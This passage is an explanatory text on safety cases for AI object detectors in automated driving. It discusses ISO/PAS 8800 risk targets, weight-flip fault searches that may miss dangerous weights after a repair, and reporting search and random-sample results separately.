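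It is also difficult to decide what failure rate would be acceptable. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that developers have already translated the risk target for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. The paper argues that they have not done this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves under certain conditions but can ask the driver to take over. Without such a target, even an accurate hazard rate for the detector doesn't show whether the car is safe enough.

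Both sides can accept a counterexample as evidence of a weakness, but they are more likely to disagree about a search that finds nothing after a repair. If the same search found 150 hazardous flips before the repair and none afterwards, the repair has probably removed the weaknesses that this search can find. But it may also have made the search less effective. For example, when an activation limit cuts off a value, the gradient there becomes zero, so a gradient-based search may overlook weights that are still dangerous. The team can check for this by adding a known weakness and seeing whether the search finds it.

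In a careful safety case, the team would therefore report the search and the random sample separately. They could state that a search of a given size found no hazardous weight flip after the repair, and that the rate of hazardous flips is below 0.01% at 95% confidence, based on 30,000 random flips without a hazard. They would have to name the fault model, the scenes and the simulator in both statements. ISO/PAS 8800 also includes a clause on re-evaluating the safety argument while the cars are in use, so the team should revisit both statements if those cars show faults that the campaign left out.
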